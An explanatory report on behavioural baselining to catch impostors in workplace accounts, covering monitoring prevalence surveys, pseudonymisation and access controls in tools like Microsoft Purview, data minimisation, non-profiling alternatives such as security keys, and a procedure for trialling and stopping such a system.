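Official surveys ask about broader kinds of monitoring. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on monitoring technology at work, cites prevalence estimates ranging from 20% to 85%. It attributes the variation to differences in definitions, the technologies and sectors covered, and people's awareness of monitoring.

The table shows some of the narrower results. The British figure comes from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*. The European figures come from a survey of workers in all EU countries, reported in the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) and Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The American figure comes from a 2024 survey described in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting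 U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026).

| People asked | What the employer monitors | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| 2,112 UK businesses | User activity | 33% |
| EU workers | Internet use | About 14% |
| EU workers | Calls or emails | 12% |
| 1,273 US workers | Computers, phones and other devices | 52% |

None of these figures shows whether the software compares employees with their own past behavior. A company that only logs sign-ins could truthfully answer that it monitors user activity. Workers can report only the monitoring they know about. In another American survey, also cited by Equitable Growth, 17% of employees were not sure whether their employer used technology to monitor their performance.

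Managers are often unsure what is monitored, too. The Chartered Management Institute polled more than 900 British managers in 2025, and about a third said their organization monitored staff online. Almost as many didn't know what tracking took place, according to ITPro's *The rise of 'bossware' means workers have nowhere to hide from management*. Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025) reports that 55% of the managers who supported monitoring said it protected sensitive data, while 27% said it helped manage performance and workload.

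There is less evidence on disclosure. Equitable Growth surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025, and 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. Provisions requiring notice were the most common, and those giving workers access to the data the least. More than 40% didn't know what their contract contained, so the true share could be higher. Most American workers have no union contract, so these figures don't cover them.

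ExpressVPN's *U.S. survey* reports that about three in four companies monitor online activity, but only 22% of employees know that their own employer does. ExpressVPN sells privacy software, and some of the other 78% may have signed a monitoring policy and forgotten it.

There appears to be no survey of who can see an employee's anomaly score or how long employers keep profiles. Product documentation shows only what the software allows. Splunk's *Detecting insider threats* says analysts can look up any user and see that person's behavior across every system and machine on the network. Unless the employer restricts access, this includes employees who have never triggered an alert.

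### Hiding names until there is a case

Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management looks for signs of data theft, leaks and security violations by people inside a company. Its privacy settings would also suit a tool for catching impostors, though that is not its main purpose. By default, an analyst who opens an alert sees a random label such as "AnonIS8-988" instead of the employee's name. The software also hides the employee's title and department, which might otherwise reveal who they are.

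Microsoft lists several places where the name still appears:

- the details of an activity or file, and the text of the file itself
- the list of prioritized alerts produced by Microsoft's AI triage agent
- alerts that a company exports to other security software or to Microsoft's tool for legal investigations

Hiding employees' names therefore protects them least once an analyst starts reading documents or sends the alert elsewhere. An analyst may also recognize someone from their work alone, especially in a rare role. If an administrator turns the setting off, the software shows the names of everyone with a current or past match, including people investigators cleared long ago.

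heise's *Microsoft Purview* reports that since 2026 analysts using Microsoft's software have also been able to view employees' AI prompts and the responses if the software links them to a risk indicator. Microsoft planned to switch this function on by default. The employee stays pseudonymous until an authorized analyst reveals the name, but a prompt asking for help with a letter about their illness might identify them before then.

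#### Roles, approval and logs

In Purview, administrators choose the indicators in each policy, such as downloading files from company storage, and indicators are off until they do. Administrators cannot open alerts, while investigators can open alerts but cannot change the policies. This makes it harder for one person to target a colleague and then read the results, though Microsoft notes that administrators can let investigators adjust indicators and thresholds from within an alert.

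A stricter arrangement requires two people to agree before a name is revealed. The analyst writes down why the pseudonymous evidence justifies it, and someone outside the security team, such as a data protection officer, approves or refuses. Microsoft's privacy guide lists four principles (pseudonyms, separate roles, opt-in and audit logs) but not two-person approval, so an employer may have to set it up as an office procedure. It protects employees only if the second person sometimes refuses, so counting refusals would help show whether the approval is real. In the Dutch Uber case, the appeal court found a two-person review largely symbolic.

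Audit logs record who did what in the system. Purview keeps them by default, and they include administrators' views of an employee's activity. Lawyers who reviewed the US Commerce Department's investigations unit could not count its email searches, and such a log would have helped them. But a log deters snooping only if someone independent reads it, and it won't capture a phone request to a colleague who has access.

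#### Keeping security data away from managers

Completely separating security from human resources is impractical because a baseline needs personnel records. Splunk calls HR data, such as job titles and reporting lines, the most essential input for its product. The employer can still give security job titles and dates of leave while sending nothing back to HR until an investigation has produced evidence other than the score.

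Employers reuse monitoring tools for new purposes. Seven of the 11 organizations interviewed for *Digital Surveillance*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, said employers could misuse such tools by using them for purposes they were not designed for. Trade association representatives told the GAO that most of the tools were designed for safety and security and could measure productivity poorly. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, heard from workers whose employers had introduced vehicle tracking for insurance and later used it to judge performance.

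A collective agreement can prohibit such reuse. The TUC reports that the Communication Workers Union negotiated one that lets Royal Mail use new technology to improve productivity but not to threaten discipline. A works agreement on baselining could set the same limit and give staff representatives access to the audit log.

#### Deletion dates and published counts

Raw data and the records behind alerts need different retention periods. The software can often discard raw events quickly. For example, a moving average does not need old records, so the employer could delete each day's file records after updating the profile. The employer has to keep the records behind an alert longer, because the employee may need them to contest it.

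An employer can also publish how many people the system flagged, how many it flagged wrongly and how many real impostors it found. These totals would let staff judge whether the intrusion was worthwhile. They should include the average number of false alarms per person and the highest number for any one person. In a small office, totals by department could identify someone, so the employer may have to combine several departments or years.

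#### Whether the safeguards work

Microsoft says that hiding names reduces bias. This is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have compared investigators who can see names with investigators who cannot. Purview customers who leave pseudonyms on also lose one of the product's analysis tools, the data risk graph, which Microsoft disables while names are hidden. There appear to be no public figures on how many customers leave pseudonyms on.

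The best general evidence on safeguards is an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Nearly 90% said their firm had at least one measure to govern it, and almost two thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. These are managers' own accounts, and a written guideline is enough to count as a measure. The OECD says more research is needed on how well the measures work.

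Consultation has some experimental support. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives negotiated the design of a new technology. They could agree on designs that they expected to preserve productivity and improve job quality. The experiment did not measure these effects, and Milanez calls for larger experiments in more sectors and countries.

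### Storing less about each person

Access rules work only if people follow them, but data the employer never collects can't be leaked or reused for another purpose. The table lists three ways to collect less.

| Technical limit | What the company's server no longer holds | What someone could still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Store feature values or vectors, not messages | The readable text | Habits, contacts and hours if they are among the features, and who wrote an unsigned text |
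| Match on the employee's own device | The profile and the raw timings | When the person was active, and how often they failed the check |
| Store coarser times | The exact minute of each action | Night work, regular absences and changes of routine |

#### Vectors instead of messages

Anyone who can read the numbers IdentityMailer keeps for an email can see, for example, that an employee wrote to a trade union's address on a Tuesday evening. Leaving out the recipients would hide whom the employee wrote to but make the system less accurate.

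A vector from a neural network is harder to read but not anonymous. An employer that holds LUAR vectors for all its staff could compute one for an anonymous complaint and look for the nearest match. The match might be wrong, but the complainant would still be at risk. Depending on the network, someone might also be able to reconstruct part of the original text. Encrypting the vectors and removing the software's other functions would reduce these risks, but the employer would still have the means to make the comparison.

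#### Matching on the device

With on-device matching, the laptop builds a profile of the employee's typing rhythm and keeps it in protected storage. It compares new typing with the profile and sends the server only a pass or a fail, so a thief who breaks into the server finds no typing profiles.

The results alone reveal personal information. A pass every ten minutes from nine to five is a record of attendance, and a rising number of failures could point to an injury or a tremor. The laptop can send less by reporting only failures that last for some time, but then the employer can't tell whether a lack of reports means there were no such failures or the program was disabled.

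The main security weakness of on-device matching is that an intruder who fully controls the laptop may be able to falsify the result. Special hardware can sign the result to show which program produced it, but cannot easily prove that a person pressed the keys. On-device matching also makes it hard to compare employees with their colleagues or to recognize someone on a replacement laptop.

#### Coarser times

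A profile of working hours does not need exact times. The rarity score that Ghantasala and colleagues use for sign-ins needs only the number of sign-ins in each hour of the day, so 24 counts can replace a list of 200 sign-in times. The counts would still show that an employee often works at midnight, but not on which nights.

Short events are harder to detect in coarser data. If the software counts downloads once a day, it can't stop a theft that takes ten minutes. Typing rhythm is an extreme case because people's rhythms differ by milliseconds. The software has to time keystrokes precisely, so the only real way to keep less data is to discard the timings once it has calculated the score.

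### Measures that need no personal profile

Many impersonations succeed because the attacker needs only a password to log in or an email to get money transferred. Four ordinary measures address these weaknesses without recording employees' behavior.

#### Phishing-resistant keys

A security key is a small device, or a protected part of a phone or laptop, that holds a secret. The employee touches the key to sign in.

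1. The website sends the browser a random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the page that the employee is actually visiting.
3. The key signs both with a secret that never leaves it.
4. The website checks the signature and the address.

A fake page has the wrong address, so the thief gets no signature that works on the real site. The fake Office 365 page in the Unatrac fraud captured the finance chief's password, but it could not have captured a usable signature.

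Google said in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. In 2019, Google and researchers from two American universities reported that security keys had stopped all targeted attacks on consumer accounts, compared with 90% for prompts on a phone and 76% for codes sent by text message. Google was reporting on its own products and users, but how security keys work explains the results, which are much stronger than any published for a behavioral baseline.

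The weak point is the process for replacing a lost key. If a thief can phone the help desk, claim to have lost the key and register a new one, the key offers no protection, so the employer must check identity strictly before registering a replacement.

In the UK government survey, 47% of businesses and 90% of large ones used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The share using phishing-resistant keys must be lower, because these figures also include texted codes, which a fake login page can collect and pass on.

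#### Device binding

Device binding lets employees sign in only from computers that the company has registered. Each computer holds its own secret in a protected chip, so a thief who steals a password cannot use it from another computer. Device binding would probably have stopped the Unatrac intruder.

Allowing access only from company-owned devices does not stop a North Korean worker who controls a company laptop in an American laptop farm, because the laptop really does belong to the company. In the British survey, 66% of businesses had this restriction, but a business with only a written rule and no technical block would also be counted.

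#### Confirming payments through a second channel

Before paying a new account or changing bank details, staff call the person who asked, using a number already on file. Replying to the email doesn't work, since the thief may be reading the mailbox. In the Grand Rapids theft, a call to the human resources employee would have revealed that she had not made the request.

This measure also works when the criminal has only forged an address. The FBI recommends it, but there appears to be no published trial of how much fraud it prevents. It fails when hurried staff skip the call. A cloned voice is less of a threat if staff make the call themselves, because the criminal would also have to control the phone line.

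#### In-person checks at hiring

A hired impostor can defeat every measure described so far, because the employer gives them the account, the key and the laptop. The employer therefore has to verify the person's identity. It can compare the applicant with an identity document in person, hand over the laptop at the same meeting and later confirm that the same person is doing the work.

Amazon's published totals do not show how many impostors its in-person interviews caught. An in-person check cannot stop a genuine applicant from letting someone else do the job afterwards. A company whose staff live far away could have a trusted local office carry out the check.

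The next table matches the measures with the four situations.

| Measure | Forged sender address | Account takeover | Hired impostor | Employee misusing own access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | No effect | Stops sign-ins with phished passwords | No effect | No effect |
| Device binding | No effect | Stops sign-ins from the thief's computer | Little effect if a helper hosts the laptop | No effect |
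| Payment confirmation | Can stop the payment | Can stop the payment | Little effect | Helps if a second person must approve |
| In-person check | No effect | Helps when replacing a lost key | Strongest of the four | No effect |

A dishonest employee remains the hardest case, because the person logging in is who they claim to be. Employers can reduce the possible damage without profiling employees' behavior by limiting what each person can open. In the British survey, 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights to specific users.

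### What remains for a baseline to catch

The clearest remaining case is a hijacked live session. After a successful sign-in, a website gives the browser a token, a string of characters that lets the employee continue without signing in again. If malicious software copies the token, a thief may be able to use it from another computer without needing the security key. Short-lived tokens and tokens tied to the device that received them both help.

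If the intruder controls the employee's own computer, even those protections fail, because the security key, device and network address are all correct. Behavior may be the only thing that has changed. A typing profile would help if the intruder typed through a remote connection, but not if the intruder's software copied files. A system like Facade might flag that copying if the files did not fit the employee's job. Requiring the employee to touch the security key before each sensitive action would stop some of these attacks without a profile, although software on the computer might trick the employee into approving the wrong action.

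A baseline could also detect when a genuine employee passes the identity check and then hands their work to someone else, if the profile was built before the switch.

These cases are also difficult for baselines. The detector tested on Los Alamos data had trouble detecting a few quiet sign-ins from unfamiliar computers, and an intruder on the employee's own computer would not leave even that clue. Better sign-in security also makes impostors rarer, which lowers the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a system flags 0.1% of genuine employees a day and catches 90% of impostors. If one employee in 10,000 is an impostor, 8.3% of its alerts are correct. If keys and device binding prevent nine in ten takeovers, and the rest are equally easy to detect, that share falls to 0.9%. The argument for baselining everyone is therefore weakest at the companies with the best basic security.

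### Deciding whether to deploy a baseline

An employer could put the UK regulator's advice to "select the least intrusive means", which Employment Law Worldview (2026) quotes, into practice as follows.

1. **State the threat.** "Insider threat" is too broad to test. "An intruder uses a hijacked session to change a supplier's bank details" names an action, a group of employees and a possible loss. The employer should also record how often this has happened.
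2. **Try the less intrusive measure.** Introduce security keys and payment confirmation, then examine the incidents and near misses that still occur. If a baseline could not have detected them, there is no case for building one.
3. **Agree on the limits.** Before collecting anything, settle with staff or their representatives which data the system may use, who may reveal a name, when the data will be deleted and whether managers may ever see the results.
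4. **Run a silent trial.** Build the profiles from earlier data and score later activity, with no consequences for anyone flagged.
5. **Plant impersonations.** With the consent of the account owners, ask colleagues or outside testers to use their accounts. Some should read the owner's mailbox first and imitate it with an AI model, because strangers doing their own work are too easy a test.
6. **Count false alarms for each employee.** Compare the results with the limits set in advance, and stop if the system exceeds them.

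The number of planted impersonations determines how much the trial can prove. If the system catches all of n independent attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is about 10% for 30 attempts. For 10 attempts, the exact formula gives about 26%.

Suppose the trial covers 200 employees who can change payment details and lasts 60 working days. That gives 12,000 employee-days. If the system raises 12 false alarms, the daily rate is 0.1%, and the average employee can expect one every four years. But this average can look acceptable even if some employees are flagged far too often. If ten of the 12 alarms concern the same two people, each of them would face about 21 a year.

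At 0.1%, the group would produce about 50 false alarms a year. If the employer expects one takeover every five years and the system would catch 90% of them, it would raise roughly 280 false alarms for every takeover caught. Reviewing those at half an hour each would take about 140 hours. The average reported loss from business email compromise in 2025 was about $123,000, so the system could easily pay for itself. A purely financial calculation would therefore favor deployment even though almost every alert was wrong, because the harm of a false accusation falls mostly on the employee and not the employer. This harm is the reason to set a separate limit on false alarms per person.

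A stopping rule should be too specific to reinterpret later. For example, the employer might end the program if any employee has more than two false alarms in a quarter that a simple correction cannot fix, if the system misses more than half of the planted impersonations, or if a manager uses the data to check working hours. The right numbers depend on the threat and on what happens to people who are flagged. A year without a real impostor should not by itself count as success or failure, since the expected number per year may be well below one.

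The employer should repeat the planted tests at least once a year and after major software updates, because people's habits, AI writing tools and attackers' methods all change. If the program fails, the employer should stop it and delete the profiles. Otherwise it keeps a record of how each employee types, writes or works after it no longer has a reason to collect one.
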